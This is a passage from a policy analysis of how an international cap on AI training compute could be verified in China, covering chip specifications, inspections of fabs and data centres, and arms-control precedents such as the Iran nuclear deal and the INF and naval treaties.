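| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Operations per byte of memory traffic | 625 | 250 | about 600 |

The last row shows how much work a chip must do with each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A high number is a problem for decode, which reads the whole model to produce one more token for each conversation. It matters less for prefill and training, which both process many tokens together, so a chip designed for prefill also suits much of the work in training.

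A rough calculation supports this. A chip performs about two operations per token for each one-byte parameter it reads. The 950PR therefore needs to process about 310 tokens at once to use its full computing speed, and the 950DT about 125. In Llama 3.1's training, each group of 128 chips processed about 131,000 tokens per step. By this measure, the 950PR is about as well balanced for training as the H100, though it is half as fast.

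The 950PR's real performance would probably be worse. Some steps in training, such as applying the updates, depend mainly on memory speed. Huawei's less mature software would also slow the chip, and Huawei has not published a training speed for it. In reinforcement learning, the 950PR would generate attempts at no more than about 40% of the 950DT's speed when memory speed was the limit.

Even so, exempting the 950PR would leave a large gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 950PRs equivalent to 380,000 H100s in 2026. At the efficiency assumed in the breakout estimates, those chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 76 days, or in five months at half that efficiency. If Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory, it could also package future dies as the DT version instead of the PR.

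The two versions may diverge more in the next generation. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory that runs at 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 960PR will be twice as fast as expected at 4-bit arithmetic, according to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference, so the extra speed should help training less. But Huawei says its Ascend 960 supernode is for both large-scale training and inference, with models of up to 10 trillion parameters, according to Li's *Huawei Connect 2026* (2026).

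A more convincing inference-only chip would have permanent limits on communication. A manufacturer could build chips in small fixed groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. This would hamper conventional training for as long as the chips lasted, but it would do less against reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development needs to start early, and a treaty signed soon could not count on them. A state with its own fabs could also stop making the restricted version at any time.

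### Secret cheating and open withdrawal

Monitoring works best against a government that wants to stay in the agreement while breaking it, because inspectors need to catch such a government only once. Cankaya's whole design relies on this, and aims to make the chance of detection, multiplied by what the cheater would lose if caught, larger than what it could gain. The design does not protect against chips that inspectors have never found.

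A government that leaves the agreement openly has no need to avoid detection, so it can expel the inspectors, disconnect the taps and start training on the whole fleet. The other parties would know almost at once, because the hashes would stop arriving. This is better warning than most treaties provide, but a fleet the size of China's might finish a 10^27 run within days or weeks. The warning is therefore useful only if other governments have already decided how to respond.

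Bandwidth limits are particularly easy to undo. Scher and Thiergart note that the adjustable equipment they describe makes it easy for states to leave a treaty, and the same switch that lets a model load quickly could restore the connections needed for training. If the parties removed the fast network equipment and stored it abroad, a departing state would have to replace it before it could start training. That would lengthen the preparation time, but it would also slow lawful changes.

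Licence locks like those suggested for the MIRI draft could keep working after a state withdrew and the inspectors left, at least until the state's engineers defeated them.

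## What inspectors would have to check at fabs and data centres

Inspectors could check a limit on chip production at perhaps a few dozen plants, while checking a limit on training use across the whole fleet of chips might mean visiting thousands of buildings. But chip plants hold far more valuable secrets than data centres do. Both limits also depend on finding undeclared plants and chips. A secret chip plant would be hard to build and hide. Existing chips are much easier to hide, and China may have several hundred thousand that outsiders cannot locate.

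| | Fab declaration | Production quota | Fleet ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Plants, machines, wafers and chip designs | The same, plus yields, memory stacks, packages and serial numbers | Every accelerator, its owner and its site |
| What inspectors measure | Whether plants run as declared | Whether the counts at each stage agree | Samples of chips, power use, movements in and out |
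| Number of sites | Probably tens | Probably tens, under closer watch | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
| Main secrets at risk | Equipment and production methods | The same, plus yields | Locations of military and intelligence computers |
| Sign of a violation | An unlisted plant, machine or design | A gap between two stages | An unregistered chip or site |

### Machines, wafers and masks

In a fab declaration, a state would list its chip plants and the main machines in each, because the machines limit output. Each plant would also report its wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter the line, and the design that each batch carries. Masks, the patterned plates through which a lithography machine shines light, determine the design, so a line cannot print an accelerator without the right set. Inspectors could therefore register every set, seal the accelerator masks between runs and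 film which set goes into the machine.

Scher and Thiergart would use cameras, visits, staff interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes only permitted chips. They rate such inspections as highly feasible within a year, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings and assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

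*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Most of the paper concerns what chips compute, but the layers that rely on people could also help at fabs. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, because software enforces the approvals, several people have to sign, and the resulting chips are tested for anomalies. Many people would therefore know about a secret accelerator design in a company that followed its usual procedures, but a government could order a fab to bypass those procedures and choose the staff for their loyalty.

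Inspectors would have to watch production lines for phone processors as closely as those for accelerators. At about 20 Ascend 950s per wafer, SMIC could make 120,000 by diverting 6,000 wafers, less than 1% of its forecast advanced output for a year. Cameras could catch a simple switch from phone processors to Ascend dies, because a wafer holds about 460 Huawei phone processors but only about 143 Ascend dies. A fab could hide such a switch from the cameras by building accelerators from many small dies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a chip's function and capabilities from the outside, and they leave the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written.

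Looking inside the chip is also difficult. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no known method can image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical. This is a serious problem if a single sabotaged chip could leak secrets, but it matters much less for a quota, because a violation worth committing involves thousands of dies and inspectors can destroy a few hundred to check them. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory could strip sample chips layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope.

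Harack and colleagues doubt that governments would accept mutual verification at leading fabs. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their home governments would treat exposing those secrets as an economic and even a military risk. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, but the two studies cover somewhat different tasks. Harack and colleagues want inspectors to follow a chip's creation closely enough to be sure it has no hidden flaw. A fab declaration mainly requires counts and designs, and cameras could film wafers entering and leaving a line without filming the machines' settings.

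In China's case, even a list of machines could be sensitive, because it would show Washington which foreign suppliers SMIC still relied on and therefore which exports to block next.

### Following the silicon from wafer to accelerator

To check a production quota, inspectors would need a material balance, an account in which everything that enters a plant must leave as product or scrap, or remain in stock. The yield is the easiest number to falsify, because fabs guard it closely and it changes as their methods improve. A plant that understates its yield can set aside working dies while reporting them as failures.

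Suppose a plant starts 60,000 wafers a year, each with room for 80 large dies. Half of the 4.8 million dies work, but the plant reports a yield of 45%:

hidden dies = 60,000 × 80 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 240,000

If each accelerator needs two dies, the plant could make 120,000 accelerators beyond its declared 1.08 million, ignoring packaging losses. At the rated speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, these hidden chips would equal about 92,000 H100s. A state that declared 100,000 H100-equivalents could use them to perform 10^27 FLOP in about 150 days instead of 289. A state that declared 2.9 million would save only a few hours. Such precise accounting is therefore worthwhile only under a low limit.

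Outside estimates of SMIC's yield are far too imprecise to reveal an error of five percentage points, but counts of other components could reveal it. If each accelerator needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as the 910C does, the declared accelerators use 8.64 million stacks and the hidden ones would need another 960,000. Inspectors who could count stacks to within 1% might miss about 86,000, enough for 10,800 accelerators. They could reduce the uncertainty further by counting at the packaging plants, where an error of 0.5% would amount to 5,400 accelerators. Each finished package would then be given a serial number and entered in the chip register.

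These counts would limit how many accelerators a state could hide, but they would not find hidden dies. A state could store bare dies and package them after leaving the agreement, if it had enough memory. Huawei has shown that this works by building many of its 2025 accelerators from stockpiled dies and HBM. The 960,000 HBM stacks in the example are only about 7% of what Chinese companies acquired in late 2024. An opening inventory would therefore have to include loose dies and memory as well as finished accelerators.

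An HBM count would also miss accelerators with slower memory, such as the Ascend 950PR. Inspectors would have to identify those chips during packaging or find their logic dies.

A stricter rule could make the reported yield irrelevant by requiring the plant to hand over every failed die for destruction and counting any missing die as a working one. In the example, the plant reports 2.64 million failures but has only 2.4 million failed dies to hand over. It could make up the difference with failed dies from undeclared wafers, so inspectors would still need an accurate count of wafer starts. The rule would also show inspectors the plant's true yield.

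Checking that a fab is closed is much simpler than checking how many chips it makes, partly because there is no yield to dispute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm a shutdown, while a limit on the number of chips would require on-site surveillance and inspections. But closing SMIC's advanced lines would also stop the production of phone processors, which would be a large loss for Beijing.

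### Counting the chips that already exist

A fleet ceiling needs a baseline inventory of every accelerator in the country. Based on the shipment estimates above, China probably has more than five million physical accelerators at the end of 2026, many of them much slower than an H100. If each server holds eight and an inspector needs an hour to open and check it, a full count would take more than 300 person-years. Finishing within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for moving clusters into declared facilities would take nearly a thousand inspectors.

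Governments could manage a full inspection once, but Harack and colleagues consider frequent repeats infeasible. The researchers would use inspectors for the initial check, random checks, and visits after repairs or when another state suspects cheating.

Inspectors also need a reliable way to recognise each chip, because ordinary serial numbers are easy to fake. The H100 and some other recent chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can identify them, but nobody knows whether a determined government could extract it. For older chips, Harack and colleagues mention the cheap option of applying adhesive containing glitter and photographing the pattern. Inspectors could compare the photograph with the chip on a later visit, and a forger would struggle to reproduce the random arrangement.

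After the baseline, the register would have to record every sale, move and destruction. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras inside data centres and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should use. The comparison would be less reliable at a site that mixed old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues would reduce the work by following a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, although they expect existing chips to be a challenge.

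Random checks can show that a register is accurate but not that it is complete. If inspectors look for a few hundred registered chips and find them all, they have good evidence that few entries are false but learn nothing about chips the owner never registered. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, since it is much easier for a state to show that it has something than to show that it has nothing else.

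In China, the register would also have to include smuggled Nvidia chips. Owners would have to admit to having these chips to register them, so an amnesty might get more of them registered than extra inspectors would.

Armed forces that see accelerators as part of their strength will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest sealed containers of chips that a state could move to undisclosed places, with equipment inside that would let inspectors monitor the hardware without locating it. This remains an idea for research. Baker and colleagues worry less about revealing locations and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

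Ordinary data centres should be much easier to open to inspectors than fabs, because inspectors would mostly see the building's layout, the computers and their connections, which they need to check anyway. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from secret military equipment so that inspections stay simple.

### Adding up unlike chips

A cap measured in H100-equivalents requires an agreed rating for every chip model, and a state that designs its own chips could lie about their speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with a known one. For a more exact rating, a laboratory could take sample chips apart to find how many operations they perform per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately.

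Inspectors could not rely on a speed test alone, because a manufacturer could slow the clock or switch off part of each chip, then restore full speed with a software update after the state left the agreement. If the chips had been rated at half their real speed, the update would double the state's counted computing power without adding any chips. The rating should therefore reflect the fastest speed the hardware can sustain, even if the owner normally runs it more slowly.

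Even honest ratings would be disputed because H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance. A state could hold nearly seven Nvidia H20s in place of one H100, and the H20s' fast memory would suit the inference stage of reinforcement learning. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT would count equally despite their different memory.

The parties could add a limit on total memory speed, but chip designers would have two limits to work around. Beijing could argue for ratings based on real performance, since Huawei's chips reach a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. Washington could reply that Huawei's software would improve after the count, raising the chips' real performance.

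### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden capacity will fail before the monitoring of known and newly made chips does. A small data centre looks like many other buildings, but inspectors can monitor a known chip even if it is part of a small cluster.

Satellites work well for finding data centres that draw at least about 10 megawatts, the power demand of roughly 10,000 H100s. A 10-megawatt data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has large cooling equipment. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside such a small building stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use, and a facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

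The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that hides its data centres could also keep larger ones from being detected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

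Electricity records give weaker evidence. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but this is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power at that scale. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts. A state could also avoid the records by generating its own power.

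The agreement's training limit determines whether small hidden sites matter. At the 16-bit training speed used in the breakout estimates, a thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, but would need about 79 years to reach 10^27. For the larger run, a government would have to link many hidden sites. Ten sites of 10,000 H100s each could finish it in about 289 days if linking them did not slow the training.

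China would find it easier to hide Nvidia chips than Huawei's. At the power use estimated for Huawei's Horinger data centre, a 10-megawatt site could run Ascend chips equivalent to only about 4,800 Nvidia H100s, so hiding the same computing power would take twice as many sites as it would with Nvidia chips. This advantage for inspectors would shrink as chips improved. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly gain in performance per watt, at which a 10-megawatt site could provide four times as much computing power after three years.

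Scher and Thiergart are even less hopeful about searching for buildings. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips and link the clusters for training, though each cluster would use as much electricity as about 5,500 American homes. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory. Baker and colleagues similarly treat satellites and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to stronger methods. Satellites would miss a data centre under the sea, for example, but the state might need help from one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees could reveal the project.

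The studies disagree more about how far inspectors can rely on whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. Baker and colleagues count each as a full layer of verification but call its effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues see severe limits when the stakes are high, because a government can keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation, or employ only people it trusts. Their doubts seem especially relevant to a secret programme run by a powerful state.

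Registering every new chip would make the search easier over time, because inspectors would need to find only the chips that a state hid at the start, and these will eventually wear out or become obsolete. A production limit could also help by slowing the growth in computing power. Baker and colleagues mention rules on hardware manufacturing as a costly way to keep verification workable for longer. Neither measure would correct an inaccurate baseline in the first few years, when China's hidden chips would still be useful.

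### Inspecting a separate Chinese supply chain

Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about new chips depends on a few suppliers outside China (TSMC, ASML and three HBM makers), so inspectors would have few places to visit.

China probably also has few enough plants for inspectors to cover, although they would have to include SMIC, CXMT, smaller chipmakers, packaging plants and the fabs that Huawei is reportedly building. A material balance should work at these plants as well as at TSMC's, but the usual methods of checking it from outside would be much weaker.

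Harack and colleagues suggest tracking extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to identify all the relevant fabs, and Scher and Thiergart think such tracking could help prevent secret chip production for years. SMIC makes accelerators without these machines, so this method would miss its fabs. Tracking the older machines that SMIC uses would mean following more machines, including those in plants that make many other kinds of chips.

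In China, the counts of logic dies and memory would also be less independent of each other. A false figure from a fab in Taiwan would have to agree with the shipping records of a memory maker in South Korea, but the Chinese government could instruct its logic, memory and packaging companies to report matching false figures. Inspectors would have to count at each stage themselves, because comparing company records would add little.

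Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could currently build a covert fab for frontier AI chips because the plant would be too large and complex. This is probably true of China too. A more realistic danger is secret production in a known plant, especially one that officially makes phone processors or whose capacity outsiders have never measured.

The proposed fallback is to halt any fab that inspectors cannot track, but foreign suppliers have less to withhold from a Chinese fab than from one in Taiwan or South Korea. If a Chinese fab expelled its inspectors, other governments would know at once, but the fab could keep running.

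## What arms control shows about limiting production, stocks and use

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the closest precedent for a compute cap because it limited use, stocks and production together. In February 2021, as Iran was abandoning the deal, it shut international inspectors out of the workshops that make its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Nobody outside Iran has known since then how many it has. Older treaties on missiles and battleships tested narrower ideas, such as checking a factory from outside its gate or holding fleets to fixed ratios. The record suggests that a limit on use is fragile when a country holds a large stock, and that inspectors who lose access to production sites may never recover an accurate count.

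### The limits in the Iran deal

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The table gives the deal's main limits from *Annex I*, as published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

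| What the deal covered | Limit | Duration | Nearest counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Training-use cap |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years | Trained models |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years | Fleet ceiling |
| Making new IR-1s | None until spares fell to 500, then replacements only | 10 years | Production quota |
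| Making key centrifuge parts | Inspectors count every part and watch the machines | 20 years | Fab declaration |

The comparison with AI is weakest for enriched uranium, which stores work that centrifuges have already done. A trained model similarly stores computation that a later training run can build on. But Iran could reduce its stockpile by shipping uranium abroad, whereas a state that handed over a model could keep a copy.

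The Obama White House, in *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, said the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least 12. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that American intelligence expected the other steps in building a bomb to take about a year, but that Iran could do them while producing the uranium.

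A rough calculation shows where the 12 months came from. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, from natural uranium takes some 5,400 units, and an IR-1 centrifuge performs about 0.9 units a year. Enriching the uranium to 3.67% takes nearly three quarters of that work.

| Stock at breakout | 20,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
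|---|---|---|
| Enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb | 1 month | 4 months |
| 300 kg of 3.67% uranium | 3 months | 12 months |

The official estimate of Iran's breakout time before the deal was longer than one month, partly because about half of its centrifuges were not running. On these figures, cutting only the uranium or only the centrifuges would have left a breakout time of three or four months. Limits on chips can also reinforce each other, as a production quota and an equipment limit did in the earlier breakout calculations.

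Iran needed few new centrifuges because it had a surplus of more than 13,000. The deal put these in monitored storage at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and let Iran use them as spares. This arrangement made a near-halt in production easy to accept, but it also left Iran with machines it could reinstall if the deal failed.

To check centrifuge production, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on rotor tubes and bellows, the precision parts that spin inside a centrifuge. Iran had to declare its stock of these parts and the specialised machines that made them. Counting the parts limited how many finished centrifuges Iran could hide, and counting high-bandwidth memory could do the same for AI accelerators. The surveillance was due to last ten years longer than the limit on installed centrifuges, so the other parties would have seen a build-up after that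 limit expired. An agreement on chips could likewise keep fab declarations in force after a quota ended.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of verification at €10.4 million a year, which is cheap. But the procedure for visiting an undeclared site could take 24 days if Iran objected. That delay was tolerable when the breakout time was a year. China's present fleet of AI chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about ten days, so under a compute agreement that copied the procedure, inspectors might arrive two weeks after a training run of that size had finished.

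### What happened when production monitoring stopped

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then abandoned them in steps. Inspectors detected and reported these steps for almost two years, but their warnings did not bring either government back to the deal.

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped all the extra inspections under the deal. Cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept recording for a time, but Iran withheld the recordings. In early 2022 it opened a new workshop in Isfahan, then moved the machines from its old one at Karaj to Natanz, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Moves Machines for Making Centrifuge Parts to Natanz* (2022). That June it had the cameras removed. A chip fab would be far harder to move, so inspectors locked out of one would still know where it was.

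The IAEA (2022) warned that even with complete records from Iran, it would be very hard to confirm the number of centrifuges. By 2025 the agency had concluded that it could never re-establish what Iran had made during the gap in monitoring. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, calculated that if Iran had made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites between 2021 and 2025, it would have over 1,300 unused advanced machines. If Chinese companies hid the same proportion of a year's accelerator production at their 2026 rate, they would have about 110,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden stock of that size would matter mainly if the fleet ceiling were low.

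By June 2025 Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges and held 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs. Enriching uranium to that level takes about 98% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran would have needed "probably less than one week" to produce enough material for the first bomb.

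Going back to the 2015 limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. A compute agreement would have the same problem if it lapsed and the parties later revived it. They could remove the extra chips, but engineers would still know how to make better ones and train models more efficiently.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Aaj TV's *US intelligence* reports that American intelligence estimated Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes, and nine months to a year after them. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that a second, longer war, which began in February 2026, left the estimate unchanged. The two bombing campaigns therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need,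 and left the outside world knowing much less about the programme.

A memorandum in June 2026 aimed to halt the fighting and allowed 60 days for nuclear talks, but it did not limit Iran's nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) argues that the 2015 terms would no longer be enough because the programme has changed so much. In November the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency could not say whether the plant contained any uranium.

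This is a discouraging precedent for the MIRI draft, which relies on sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Strikes on Chinese data centres might stop a training run, but without inspectors, other states would then have to estimate how many chips had survived. China could also retaliate in ways that Iran could not.

### Watching the gate of a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Harack and colleagues say new verification methods helped make the treaty possible. One was continuous monitoring at the gates of a missile plant in each country.

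The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. It still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal and had a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant for 13 years. They could measure any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, take X-ray images of missile canisters and open as many as eight canisters a year. They had no right to tour the production lines. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

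The inspectors only had to establish that the plant made no SS-20s, and the arrangement did not limit how many SS-25s the Soviet Union made. The closest equivalent for chips would be a rule that lets a fab make phone processors but no accelerators. The arrangement shows that rival governments can check such a rule without learning how the plant works, which should interest a government that wants to protect its fabs' secrets.

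Missiles were physically much easier to monitor, though, because an SS-20 was more than 16 metres long and few trucks or railway wagons could carry one. A person can carry several accelerator dies in a pocket, so inspectors at a fab could not rule out small vehicles.

Gate monitoring also covered only the plants that the treaty named. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, from a different manufacturer. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. This is a reason to have China declare every advanced fab and to continue monitoring for as long as the limit lasts.

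### Missiles and warheads in reserve

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, mainly limited deployed long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, meaning those ready for use on missiles, submarines and bombers. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads by its counting rules but did not limit the number in storage. The United States kept roughly as many in reserve as it deployed.

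Many missiles also had room for more warheads. The United States reduced its Minuteman III missiles, which originally carried three warheads, to one each. Its stored warheads were in effect a reserve for exceeding arms control limits. It could load them onto bombers within days or weeks, but adding them across the land-based missile force would probably take a year or more.

START's negotiators did limit part of the reserve. Each side could keep no more than 250 spare missiles for its mobile land-based launchers, which were hard to find and might be reloaded in secret. When a side removed more than two warheads from a missile, it generally had to destroy the platform that held them and replace it with one that held fewer. The negotiators thus paid most attention to reserves that a state could convert quickly and secretly. By that standard, the case for a stock limit is stronger for inference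 chips than it was for stored warheads, because a prepared government could switch the chips to training in weeks, and outsiders could not easily track the work without inspectors.

New START also reduced monitoring of production. It dropped the permanent American presence at Votkinsk and relied on data exchanges, serial numbers and up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and when the treaty expired in February 2026, each side still had its stored warheads and the missiles to carry them. The proposed treaty to end production of uranium and plutonium for weapons would likewise leave states with material for weapons if it did not cover existing stocks.

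Both governments could tolerate these reserves because each already had enough deployed weapons to destroy the other, so another thousand warheads would not have let either side win a nuclear war. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that AI may lack this source of stability, since a large enough lead could become a lasting monopoly. If so, the START precedent offers little reassurance about a training-use cap. A reserve of chips is more like a reserve of warheads if rivals can soon catch up with a lead in AI.

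### Fleets fixed by ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each party's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the parties largely stopped building them for ten years. They also scrapped dozens of existing or unfinished ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took several years to build, so its existence was hard to conceal.

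The ceilings held for well over a decade, though competition moved to ships they did not cover. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built many large ones until a second treaty, in 1930, restricted those too. If a quota covered only chips above a certain speed, chipmakers could similarly respond by making more chips just below it.

Japan also built lawful ships that it could convert later. It gave its Mogami-class cruisers 6.1-inch guns to meet the 1930 limits, then replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaties lapsed. It designed several supply ships for submarines and seaplanes so that shipyards could turn them into aircraft carriers, which took about a year per ship. These ships are perhaps the closest historical parallel to accelerators built for inference but intended for later use in training, though a chip like the Ascend 950PR would need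 less alteration than the ships did.

Japan had asked for a fleet 70% as large as America's and accepted 60%, along with an American promise not to build new fortifications on most of its western Pacific islands. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and it later walked out of talks on a replacement after the other powers refused it equality. A ratio based on current computing power would be much more unequal, since the United States has an estimated 12 times as much as China.

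Japan began the battleship Yamato in November 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. Japan hid the ship's true size, but it had given notice of withdrawal seven years before the ship entered service. The United States used part of that time to expand its own navy, and in 1940 Congress authorised a 70% increase in the fleet. The US Navy commissioned 17 large Essex-class carriers before the end of the war.

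Because the treaty had limited ships but not shipyards, the country with the greatest industrial capacity gained most once the limits ended. A cap on chip stocks that did not limit fabs would probably favour the United States in the same way, as long as Taiwan and South Korea kept supplying it. The main difference is that a state with a large stock of chips could finish a banned training run before its rival's fabs had produced enough chips to matter.

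### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Missiles and battleships had no civilian use, so limits on them saved money, whereas a limit on accelerators would deprive businesses, hospitals and scientists of computing power they want. Enriched uranium has civilian uses too, but Iran could buy reactor fuel abroad, and the other parties to the nuclear deal promised to help it do so. The only comparable substitute anyone could offer China for its accelerators is computing power in other countries, which those countries could cut off.

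Civilian use also makes inspection more sensitive. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are easy to distinguish from other structures, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI clusters fall between the two. They are visible, but one cluster may serve companies, researchers and spies, and an inspector checking for banned training could learn about all these users. Better analysis increases this risk by letting a rival extract more secrets from the same inspection data. Daley fears a cycle in which governments restrict access to protect secrets, and their rivals become less certain of compliance and demand even more access.

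Technical progress is also faster. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and is still in use, while leading AI chips remain useful for frontier training for only about four years. This helps inspectors, because a hidden stock of chips loses value faster than a hidden warhead, but it weakens any ceiling that counts chips. The Iran deal addressed technical progress by confining enrichment to the oldest centrifuges and requiring approval before Iran built prototypes of new types. The MIRI draft would similarly restrict chip research, but it would freeze one of the world's largest commercial industries, whereas Iran's programme was small and state-run.

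The Iran deal also provided for 130 to 150 designated inspectors in a country with about 20,000 centrifuges, while China probably has more than five million AI accelerators.

Nuclear inspectors can also use radiation. INF inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the SS-25, which had one warhead, from the SS-20, which had three. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and test the cloth for uranium particles, which can reveal enrichment years after it happened. A data centre gives off heat while it runs, but a training run leaves no such residue in the building. Inspectors who returned after a long absence would have to rely on records the state had kept, and the finished model could be on a few hard drives somewhere else.

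## What Beijing has said and done about limits and inspection

Beijing does not appear to have taken a public position on production quotas, fleet ceilings or inspections for AI chips. Its industrial policy, talks with Washington and arms control record suggest it would resist a production quota most strongly, because making more chips is a central aim of national policy. A training-use cap would interfere with that aim much less. An equal fleet ceiling might appeal to Beijing, but it would require Washington to give up most of its chips.

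### A national policy of making more chips

China set up its main state chip fund in 2014. The fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds combined. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, that China had to master high-end chips and build AI hardware and software under its own control. That October, the Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to make breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies.

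According to CSIS, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads a Party commission on science and technology that was created in 2023. He also heads a group that approves mergers in the chip industry and directs research money to technologies that China cannot yet make for itself. Xi could overrule Ding and the other officials in charge, but a production quota would require them to hold back the industry they are responsible for building up.

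The government has also pushed companies to buy Chinese AI chips. According to press reports in 2025, regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and told data centres with state funding to use domestic chips. Some local governments reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used them.

China's treatment of the more powerful H200 is better evidence of its priorities. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so the licences covered about 750,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of China's estimated fleet at the end of 2026. American licence conditions also held up sales, but a government that mainly wanted more computing power quickly would probably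 have let the chips in. Beijing seems to have accepted a shortage to keep the market for Huawei and other Chinese makers.

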